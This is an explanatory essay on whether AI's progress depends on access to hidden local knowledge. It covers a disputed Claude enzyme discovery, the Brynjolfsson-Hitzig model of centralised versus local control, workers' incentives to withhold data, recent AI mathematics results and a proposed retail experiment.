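A team at the University of Copenhagen had written down its private knowledge and shared it with an AI model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude had found an unknown group of enzymes next to a series of repeats in DNA. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The News International's *Anthropic reveals how Claude AI helped discover novel CRISPR-like enzyme* (2026) reported that about 950 copies of Claude had taken part and that the DNA came from viruses that infect bacteria. The search took 21 hours. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction.

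Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at Copenhagen, said that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work, which the team had discussed with Claude. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic responded that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them, *The New York Times* reported in September.

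The two groups may have made the discovery independently. Claude was searching DNA databases, where anyone who looked in the right way could have found the pattern, and separate groups of scientists noticed CRISPR's own repeats years apart. If the discoveries were independent, Copenhagen's secrecy protected very little, because a capable reasoner could get the same result from records that were already open.

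Mestre's explanation would make the finding weaker evidence for brainpower. Suppose there are a million protein families to search, and a scientist who knows the field suggests a thousand to look at closely. Finding the right family among a million takes about 20 bits of information, and the suggestion supplies ten of them. The scientist could honestly describe that one-sentence suggestion as high-level direction, even though it provides half the information needed.

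Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing every instruction its scientists gave. It could also repeat the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before the Copenhagen team's conversations. A success would rule out a leak through training, but an older model might fail simply because it is less capable.

Researchers outside the company can't inspect its training data, so they have to rely on what the company tells them about how it uses their conversations. Biologists must describe their unpublished results to get useful help, so they face a version of Arrow's paradox. If enough of them decide the help isn't worth the risk, AI models will have less access to unpublished science, whether or not anything leaked from Copenhagen.

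## Whether AI makes it efficient to bring local knowledge to one centre

A biologist can decline to show unpublished results to an AI company, but an employee has less say over what her employer records. Suppose a chain buys the greengrocer's shop and nine others like it, and keeps the managers on. Head office could gather what all ten know about their streets and set the price of peaches itself, or leave the price to them. By Hayek's argument, the managers should set it, because head office can't get their knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI able to do all human cognitive work would often reverse this conclusion, by making local knowledge transferable and letting one decision-maker handle far more of it.

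### Two café managers and their headquarters

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. First, the three agree who will own the cafés. Then each of them invests effort that no contract can specify in advance. A manager might, for example, spend her evenings finding out what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the earnings, and each one's share depends partly on what they could have earned without the others.

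More exactly, each party receives its Shapley value, the average amount it adds over every order in which the three could have joined the business. In three of the six orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can earn alone, because the managers can't team up without headquarters in the model. In one order she joins second, after headquarters, and in the other two she joins last.

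Two numbers help to decide who should own the cafés:

- The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more an extra bit of effort is worth when it goes into both cafés under joint control instead of one. If λ is 1.5, coordination makes the effort 50% more valuable.
- Local autonomy, α, compares what a manager's extra effort is worth when she runs her café alone with what it is worth when she runs it with headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

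Suppose an extra evening of research is worth £12 when a manager and headquarters have only her café to work with. If α is 0.2, it is worth £2.40 when she works alone. If she owns the café, she can expect a sixth of £12 plus half of £2.40, or £3.20. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can earn nothing alone, but she gets a sixth of £12 × λ, or £2 × λ. (She also gets a third of what the evening adds when all three work together, but that is the same in both cases.) Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to do the research if λ is above 1.6. For any α, the condition is:

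λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. In this model, everybody tends to invest too little because each keeps only part of the benefit. Central ownership therefore produces more in total when the condition holds.

This calculation assumes that headquarters can acquire what the managers know. In Hayek's case it can't, and a café is useless to anyone who lacks the knowledge that goes with it. Owning the second café then adds nothing to a deal between headquarters and the first manager, so λ doesn't affect who should own the cafés. If an evening's research is worth *v* to the two of them, the manager gets *v*/6 when headquarters owns her café and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 when she owns it. Headquarters invests the same amount either way. The managers should therefore own the cafés.

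### How much headquarters can handle

Even when local knowledge can be sent to headquarters, someone there has to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that people reason consciously at about 60 bits a second. At that rate, if 100 shops each make 1,000 sales a day and each sale takes 100 bits to describe, one person would need about 46 hours to process one day's sales.

The third version of the model therefore has *N* cafés, of which headquarters can process only *K*. If the cafés are alike, central ownership wins when:

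λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, the second bracket is about 1.24, and the threshold falls quickly as headquarters becomes able to process more cafés.

| Cafés headquarters can process (*K*) | Coordination gain (λ) that guarantees central ownership wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.44 |
| 2 | 6.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 |
| 8 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K*, because a model can read hundreds of pages at once and look up more records as needed. A coordination gain of 1.5 would guarantee that central ownership wins if *K* is 10, but not if *K* is 8.

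These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If λ is below the threshold, central ownership may still be better, for example because headquarters' own investments matter much more than the managers'. A lower threshold means that central ownership is certainly better in more cases, but it doesn't show where central ownership becomes worse.

The formula also assigns no value to what headquarters and a café's manager could achieve together when headquarters owns the café but can't process it. This assumption is harsh, because a real chain would probably let those managers carry on much as before. If their effort kept its ordinary value, the threshold with *K* at 5 would be about 1.49 instead of 2.49. The limit on processing would then be a weaker reason to decentralise than the formula implies, and removing it with AI would be a weaker reason to centralise.

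Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for any real business. In a simpler version they presented in September 2025, with one entrepreneur and a headquarters, who should own the knowledge depends on whose investments matter more, even when the knowledge is transferable. The push towards the centre in the full model therefore comes from the gain from coordination, and transferable knowledge only allows headquarters to exploit that gain.

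### Cookies, satellites and market share

Their best evidence comes from shops. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push, and when to call in extra staff or hand out free samples. The company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said in 1987 that "the manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan".

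Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in the same year, so managers there could see each store's sales as they happened. By 1991 its software was producing each store's restocking orders, and central managers decided what every store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that a shopkeeper might once have known best which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but that Walmart's analysts can now find such preferences in the till data.

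They also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

Mrs. Fields and Walmart show that moving information to headquarters can move decisions there too, as the model predicts. Both companies used ordinary computing, decades before language models. A cookie is much the same in every shop, and a till records each sale automatically, so this local knowledge was the easiest to codify. The cases are therefore weak evidence on whether AI can codify a manager's sense of which customers are about to leave.

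Market share is weaker evidence, because it measures the size of firms, not who makes decisions inside them. A chain can grow by buying cheaply in bulk while still letting its managers choose the displays. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies linking concentration to spending on information technology, but they accept that past trends need not predict what more powerful AI will do. A better test, which they propose for future research, would be whether managers lose authority after their firm adopts AI.

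Their one example of AI making a shop's decisions is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model ran a small online shop in 2025. The shop failed to make a profit, and the model made some absurdly bad choices. Even a success would not have shown whether one machine should manage a thousand shops, because the project tested only one.

### Why decisions might stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions could stay local anyway, such as that people may remain better at reading faces or handling rare cases. They answer that this contradicts the premise that AI can do all cognitive work. That is fair in a thought experiment, but a firm deciding what to do with today's AI can't assume the premise.

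Distance causes delays that intelligence can't remove. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act by itself, and trading firms put their computers beside the exchange to save thousandths of a second. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) studies the general trade-off, in which broader information helps coordination but is older when it arrives. Head office could see all ten greengrocers' sales at closing time, but a shop's manager can see during the day that nobody is buying the peaches. A live feed from the tills would remove most of her advantage, because peaches spoil slowly enough that a few seconds' delay doesn't matter.

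Laws may also stop firms from merging or pooling data, and many people would want a human judge even if a machine were more accurate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that local decisions may do better during turbulence and innovation. The abstract of the published chapter says AI "can shift" the best place for control, which is slightly more cautious than "shifts" in the 2025 draft.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, his comment on the chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, the difficult skills are often in marketing and supply, while much of the local work is set out in a manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts and stock planning that once required a large company, and she might then leave the franchise.

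In the model, this would raise α. With ten cafés and a headquarters that can process all of them, raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts the threshold from 1.24 to 1.98. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could instead favour decentralisation if headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, though they still expect centralisation where coordination matters a lot. They also cite tests in which a single AI agent outperformed a team of agents. But a team working on one shared task is a poor guide to shops, where the case for local decisions is that each manager knows something different.

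AI might also reduce the need for common ownership. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI lowers the cost of coordinating both inside firms and between them, and that firms' size depends on which cost falls more. Ten independent greengrocers could have their AI agents combine their orders and get the same discount on peaches as a chain. Goldfarb notes that Amazon's marketplace and Shopify already provide logistics and payments for huge numbers of small sellers who make their own business decisions. Strauss (2026), in *Where Does Intelligence Reside?*, calls it highly speculative that AI agents will draw more production inside firms. λ measures the gain from coordination under headquarters' control, but independent shops may get much of that gain by contract, so lower coordination costs don't by themselves imply larger firms.

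### Models that each firm trains for itself

Thinking Machines makes a more basic objection in its July 2026 essay, arguing that working knowledge keeps changing, so a central AI that copied it would soon be out of date. A chef changes a recipe after seeing what comes back on the plates, and a shopkeeper rearranges a display when customers walk past it. Thinking Machines therefore wants each organisation to own a strong model and keep retraining it on the organisation's own knowledge.

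The essay cites Toyota, which in 2014 put expert craftsmen back on its production line to develop their skills. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the effort, said that people needed this knowledge to teach the machines. This is good evidence that automation can leave a firm short of people who know how to improve the machines. But Toyota wanted the craftsmen's improvements to go into its machines, so it was still codifying what they learned.

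Thinking Machines acknowledges that it benefits when its customers exploit what makes them different. Hitzig listed OpenAI, which sells centrally trained models, as an affiliation when she presented the centralising argument. Neither interest shows that the argument is wrong.

The two arguments are also not fully opposed, because Thinking Machines wants knowledge to stay with each organisation, while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask who makes decisions within one. A supermarket with 4,000 shops could train its own model on all their records, as Thinking Machines recommends, and its head office could then use the model to take every pricing decision away from the shop managers. This would centralise the shops' knowledge at head office even though it stayed within the company.

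Head office can sometimes handle constant change better than the person on the spot, because it can keep updating its model and run more trials than one manager can. With ten shops, it could test five displays in a week, each in two shops, while a manager would need five weeks to try them all in hers. She would do better on questions specific to her shop, such as whether the café opposite will take bruised fruit for jam. Head office might never think to ask that, and she may stop asking if she has no power to act on the answer.

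### Acemoglu on who controls the centre

The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate that planning by AI would be dangerous even if it worked. His example was the famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s, which he says killed five million people. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, so the famine wasn't the result of a miscalculation. A machine that gave him better information might only have helped him take more.

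Acemoglu also thought Hayek's defenders should worry about private firms. A large share of humanity could get its information from one model, and companies that control data can keep competitors out. He concluded that keeping information decentralised may require regulation, which Hayek's followers usually oppose. He named Google and Microsoft as the leaders. The field has since become more crowded, so his fear of a duopoly looks less urgent, but the concern about power doesn't depend on there being exactly two firms. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a post by an AI safety researcher, describes concentrated power as a possible "default path" because the best systems need ever more computing power, but argues that people and legislators can still choose otherwise.

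A single centre may also make people's beliefs less accurate. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model people who each receive one piece of evidence and then repeatedly adjust their opinions towards those of the people they listen to. An AI trains on everyone's opinions and feeds a summary back to them. If it retrains quickly, it learns from opinions it has already influenced, and groups that were already too influential can gain even more influence. The paper proves that a fast-updating global AI can't reliably improve on having no AI across a wide range of social networks, whereas local AIs trained on people who know about a particular topic can. Replacing those local AIs with a global one makes beliefs about at least one topic less accurate.

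In that model, no new evidence arrives after the start, so nothing corrects errors. But a retailer's AI gets new sales figures every day. If it wrongly convinces every manager that customers want plums, the mistake will soon be clear from the unsold stock. The result therefore applies better to opinions that nobody can easily check than to stock control.

### Who keeps producing the knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation could weaken people's incentives to build up skills. Their model leaves out one important reason for this because it ends after a single round, in which the manager invests and takes her share. In a real chain, headquarters would keep the record of what she knew and might not need her the following year.

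*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) adds a second period. Suppose a worker produces £100,000 a year when she uses everything she knows, and she and the firm split equally what they gain by working together. Records of her first year let the firm train an AI that could produce £60,000 without her. In the second year they have only £40,000 to split, so she gets £20,000 instead of £50,000.

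If she hides half of what she knows in the first year, the AI could produce only £30,000, and her second-year pay would be £35,000. The firm can't see what she is holding back, so it can't base her first-year wage on that. She therefore has a good reason to hide her knowledge, although doing so cuts first-year output by £50,000. The AI makes up none of this loss in the second year, because she still works there and produces more than it could. Cullen and colleagues show that even the firm can end up worse off than if it had promised not to train AI on its workers' data.

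Experiments suggest that some people hold back. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes a 2026 version of the study, in which researchers offered 971 people on a survey platform $10 for the use of answers they had already given. Among those who had just watched a video explaining that such answers could train AI, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others.

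In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 61 professionals completed a simulated work task and were then asked whether their company could reuse what they had written. Of the 30 who were told that AI systems would use it, 23 agreed, compared with 30 of the 31 who were told that human colleagues would. Both studies found more reluctance towards AI, but most people still agreed. Neither study examined whether people hide knowledge over years in a job they fear losing, where they would have more at stake.

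Paying workers for their data would give them a reason to share it. In Cullen and colleagues' 2025 survey, 70% of those who had learned about AI training wanted the right to sell their own data. But if two workers know the same things, the firm may need only one worker's records to train the AI. If one refuses a low price, the firm can buy from the other, so both may end up with almost nothing. Bargaining together would prevent this. In Cullen and colleagues' model, collective ownership leads to full sharing and leaves both workers and firms better off than without AI, though the model ignores disagreements among the workers.

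Tracing each worker's contribution is difficult too. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, describe a support worker who replaces an AI's unsuitable reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The firm may save her correction as an example for the AI to look up, then use it to train the AI, and later build a successor from that model. The firm can delete the saved example if it has kept track of the copies. But once the correction has changed a model's parameters, nobody can cleanly remove it or say how much of the model's skill came from her.

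A firm could leave more of this knowledge with the people who have it. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes a federated system instead of one central store, partly because staff may not want to write up what they know for a store they don't trust. Its designers have built a prototype but haven't measured whether firms benefit. But colleagues can consult a central store when the person who knows the answer is asleep or has left.

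People might also stop producing knowledge, rather than hide it, because AI gives them good enough answers. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that someone who studies her own problem also learns something useful to everyone else. Suppose the greengrocer could study the fruit market at a cost of £8 in time. She would gain £12 from it, and other shopkeepers would gain £10 from what she passed on. Without AI she does the work, and the total benefit after costs is £14. If an AI gives her free advice worth £9, studying would add only £3, which is less than it costs her, so she doesn't do it. She is £5 better off than before, but the other shopkeepers lose £10.

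If many people do this, the shared knowledge shrinks, which makes further study less useful and discourages more people. Acemoglu and colleagues show that shared knowledge can eventually disappear if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people readily reduce their effort in response. They suggest deliberately making the advice less precise, which would be hard to sell to customers. In their model, better ways of pooling what people discover always help.

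They cite as possible early signs the fall in activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and the decline in reading and writing on Wikipedia in subjects that ChatGPT covers well. The fall in activity is real, but it doesn't measure how much new knowledge has been lost, because many of the missing questions may have repeated ones already answered.

The complete collapse also depends on people being the only source of new shared knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some too, the stock of shared knowledge settles above zero, though it can still fall a long way. Machines can make discoveries by testing prices, but they would replace less of the greengrocer's contribution if her discoveries came from conversations with customers that nobody had instructed the machines to start.

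## How AI results differ between fields with and without hidden knowledge

If knowledge like the greengrocer's is what holds AI back, AI should advance fastest on problems that people can write down completely, and more slowly where the answer depends on conversations, habits or files it can't reach. Thinking Machines drew the same contrast in July 2026, before the year's biggest mathematical results, so those results are a reasonably fair test of the idea.

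A problem can be fully stated and still be hard. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in a few lines in 1859, and nobody could prove it for 167 years. In fields without hidden knowledge, the prediction is only that more brainpower should bring more answers.

Chess is the simplest case, since both players can see the whole board. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. After about four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. People designed its network and search method, but they gave it only the rules of chess, with no openings or human games to study. A greengrocer who learned only from her Friday sales would have about 52 results a year to learn from.

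### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis limits how irregularly prime numbers can occur. For example, there are about 279 trillion primes below 10<sup>16</sup>, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard formula for estimating that count can't be off by more than about 150 million. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a weaker theorem, also proved by AI, that would have allowed an error of roughly 100 trillion.

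Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. He added a four-page note but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

The volunteers who maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day, though nobody could have read it all in that time. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which matters because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be worthless. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several programs, written by different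 people in different languages, then checked the proof itself.

Alpöge had guided much of the work. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he chose to combine two ideas that had worked on a simplified problem, then found the right setting for them in the full one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the advances begins with a result OpenAI published on 6 October and ends on 16 November. So he and Claude could apparently use a competitor's discovery within weeks because it was public.

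His choice of approach may have drawn on tacit knowledge, since experienced mathematicians often can't say why one idea looks more promising than another. The proof is therefore good evidence that published mathematics and an expert's guidance were enough, but weaker evidence that a machine could have produced it from published mathematics alone.

### Results from a single prompt

OpenAI's results seem to have needed much less guidance. On 6 October it released papers on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. OpenAI said that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. But only ten of the proofs came with their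 prompts, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math*, so outsiders can't check the other prompts for hints.

The model also failed on most of the problems it tried. OpenAI had given it about 4,000, and by the company's count it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the total. Even after mathematicians had stated these problems precisely, brainpower was still in short supply.

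One of the results concerns the speed of multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers. For *n*-by-*n* grids, the method taught in schools takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and many expected the true limit to be 2. OpenAI's model found a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can do better. When *n* is 10,000, exponents of 3, 2.371 and 2.25 give a trillion, three billion and one billion operations, ignoring constant factors. Those factors are too large for the result to change practical computing.

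Researchers checked the faster method and the lower limit in different ways. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, lists three groups of mathematicians who re-proved or extended the faster method. Shpilka (2026) also wrote *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* within three weeks of the method's release. The lower limit comes with a Lean proof. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), the site Go Check Yourself describes rebuilding the code for one of the proof's main steps and confirming it with two separate checkers. Since most experts had expected a different answer, the model can't have got this one by absorbing their unstated beliefs.

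OpenAI's model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Suppose a thousand shops must each choose a delivery slot, and thousands of rules each link two shops, such as "the café's slot must be three after the baker's". If some timetable obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing one shop's slot fixes the slot of every shop linked to it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains that, roughly speaking, if the best timetable obeys only 99% of the rules, even a poor approximation can be extremely hard to find. With enough slots, a fast method that could always distinguish such a set of rules from one where every timetable breaks 99% of them would also solve a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

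Suppose an organizer wants to split a town's traders into two delivery rounds, separating as many feuding pairs as possible. If the best split separates 1,000 pairs, a method from the 1990s finds one that separates at least 878 on average. The proof implies that guaranteeing a noticeably better fraction for every town is as hard as that whole class of problems.

The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years. She found that this one used a "completely new bizarre code" and said that nobody could read the paper without AI's help.

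### Code that AI can read

Software inside an AI company falls between mathematics and the greengrocer's shop in how much knowledge is hidden. The code is private, but the company can let its own AI agents read all of it and run it. Still, the company's files may not record what the engineers promised a customer last week or why they abandoned a design.

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, which Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

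The difference between 90% and 26% could mean that AI writes code well but often doesn't know what its colleagues want, or that planning research is harder than programming. The rapid rise since February suggests that ability was the main constraint, because the engineers' unwritten knowledge can't have changed much in six months. But the engineers may also have learned to delegate more, or given Claude access to more of their documents. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

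Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab had also found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, sounded more optimistic in an interview published on 29 November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

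The two companies' figures aren't comparable, since a change that AI wrote entirely may still count as steered by an engineer who wrote one sentence of instructions. The figures would be more informative if the companies recorded why people stepped in. An engineer might supply a missing fact, such as that an important customer still uses an old feature, or correct the agent's reasoning when it misreads a function on the screen. METR's trials with experienced programmers couldn't separate these two reasons either.

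### AI in ordinary businesses

Results in the wider economy are much more modest. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

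This fits the prediction. Computing and publishing firms use AI most, and they work mostly with code and text, which AI can read. Shops and building firms have less of their working knowledge in files. But computing firms also employ people who enjoy trying new software, so they would probably have adopted AI early even if it had worked equally well in every field.

Profits are also a poor measure of AI's usefulness, because competition can pass the benefit on to customers. If every greengrocer in Leeds used AI to waste fewer peaches, competition might push the price of peaches down until the greengrocers' profits were no higher than before.

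The comparison with mathematics is also uneven. The mathematical results come from the strongest models, some of them unreleased, and people remember the successes more than the thousands of problems the models failed to solve. The business surveys cover ordinary employees with standard subscriptions, including those who rarely use them. A fairer comparison would give the same model to a mathematician and a shopkeeper and count every attempt.

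Selection is less of a worry for the Riemann hypothesis itself. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's argument that people could once suspect that the famous problems AI solved just happened to suit it, but that they had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem.

### Whether cheap checking explains the pattern

Mathematics also differs from shopkeeping because a computer can easily check a proof. Suppose a model gets a proof right once in 1,000 independent attempts. With a reliable checker to discard the failures, 3,000 attempts give it a 95% chance of finding at least one correct proof. Without a checker, someone has to search the 3,000 attempts for about three correct proofs. The greengrocer, by contrast, would need about 19 years to test 1,000 pricing plans for a week each.

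Checking mathematical proofs has recently become much easier. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how AI can now translate ordinary proofs into code that a computer can verify, which lets a model check its own work. In September 2026, a group of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem, which was first proved in the 1990s. By 9 November, the company could do it in 30 hours. A start-up called Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

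Yudkowsky explains the Riemann proof similarly, and he expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Leech and colleagues found that only 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release had a complete Lean certificate, which complicates this explanation slightly. The model may have found many of the others without a full formal check, although its training probably included a lot of checking. Maier notes that the three papers OpenAI withdrew after someone found a sign error had no such certificate.

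Easy checking and missing knowledge are partly the same explanation. When the greengrocer can't tell whether a price will work without trying it, she lacks a fact that nobody has yet, and checking is hard because that fact is hard to get. The two explanations differ in some cases, and the table gives examples.

| | AI can check its answers quickly | Checks are slow or unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **The needed facts are open to AI** | Chess, formal proofs | Writing a clear mathematical paper |
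| **Some needed facts are hidden from AI** | Poker, private code with good tests | Pricing peaches, spotting bad business loans |

Poker is the most useful of these examples because players hide their cards. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. It couldn't see their cards, but it could practise against itself and find out at once who had won. That quick feedback seems to have helped, but the game also hid very little information. An opponent holds one of only 1,225 possible pairs of cards, which is about 10 bits, and the program knew every possibility in advance. A shopkeeper can't list everything her customers might be thinking. She also knows things about her street that a machine doesn't, whereas in poker neither side could see the other's cards.

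OpenAI's model had access to plenty of well-written mathematics, yet it produced a paper on unique games that Moshkovitz could hardly follow. No program can certify that a paper is clear, so the difficulty of checking seems to explain this better than missing knowledge does. But knowledge of what will confuse a reader is partly tacit, and OpenAI may not have tried very hard to make its papers readable.

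Easy checking probably explains much of mathematics' lead. It can't explain all of it, because access to private facts has helped even when researchers held the checking constant. For example, the model that five drug companies trained on their private protein structures did clearly better than a copy trained only on newer public data.

### Slow adoption, rules and robots

Businesses may also just need more time. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that factories gained little at first because owners put motors into buildings designed for steam. The large gains came after owners rearranged the work around many small motors.

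If firms lack experience, those that adopted AI three years ago should be doing better than similar firms that adopted it last year, even with the same model and access to records. McKinsey's flat 37% is weak evidence against this, although recent adopters could be holding the figure down. Lack of experience also overlaps with missing knowledge, because experience can produce knowledge that nobody had before. When electric motors arrived, nobody knew the best way to lay out a factory for them, and people found out by trying.

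Rules and liability slow firms in a different way. A bank might let AI summarise a loan application but insist that a person makes the decision, because a customer it wrongly refuses may complain to a regulator. The bank can test whether this is the obstacle by letting the AI make recommendations that nobody acts on. If they are as accurate as the staff's decisions, the bank has the knowledge it needs but isn't using it. If they are worse but improve once the AI can read the branch's correspondence, missing knowledge was the problem. The bank would still find it hard to judge loans that it never made.

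Much work is physical, and some of it has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. However much AI knows, it can't stack crates without a robot. Researchers can exclude these limits by comparing only desk work, such as ordering stock or answering suppliers. If AI does as well at a builder's paperwork as at a publisher's, the builder's low use of AI is probably due to the physical side of the job.

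### An experiment with forty shops

The best test would compare firms, or parts of one firm, that differ only in how much of their data the AI can read. Studying firms that choose to open their files would be unreliable, because they probably also have tidier records and better managers. A chain of 40 greengrocers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning its shops to four equal groups. AI would order the fruit in every shop, with an older model in two groups and a newer one in the other two. In one of the two groups using each model, the AI could also read the suppliers' ledgers, staff messages and records of past orders.

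The table gives invented results for the share of orders that leave a shop with neither empty shelves nor rotting fruit.

| What the shops get | If missing records matter most | If reasoning ability matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, public information only | 50% | 50% |
| Newer model, public information only | 53% | 70% |
| Older model with the shop's records | 70% | 54% |
| Newer model with the shop's records | 74% | 73% |

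All 40 shops would start on the same day, follow the same rules, have people to move the crates, and wait equally long to see what sold. The rival explanations therefore couldn't account for a difference between the groups. With ten shops in each group, though, the chain would need to run the trial for several months to rule out chance.

If the records made no difference, the chain couldn't conclude that the AI had all the knowledge it needed, because the managers might never have written the useful part down. The chain could then let the AI in half the shops ask the manager ten questions a day. If orders improved in those shops, the missing knowledge was something the managers could state, and the AI had found it by asking. If orders didn't improve, the managers could place some orders themselves. If they still did better than the AI, they probably know something that they can't put into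 words or that the AI didn't ask about.
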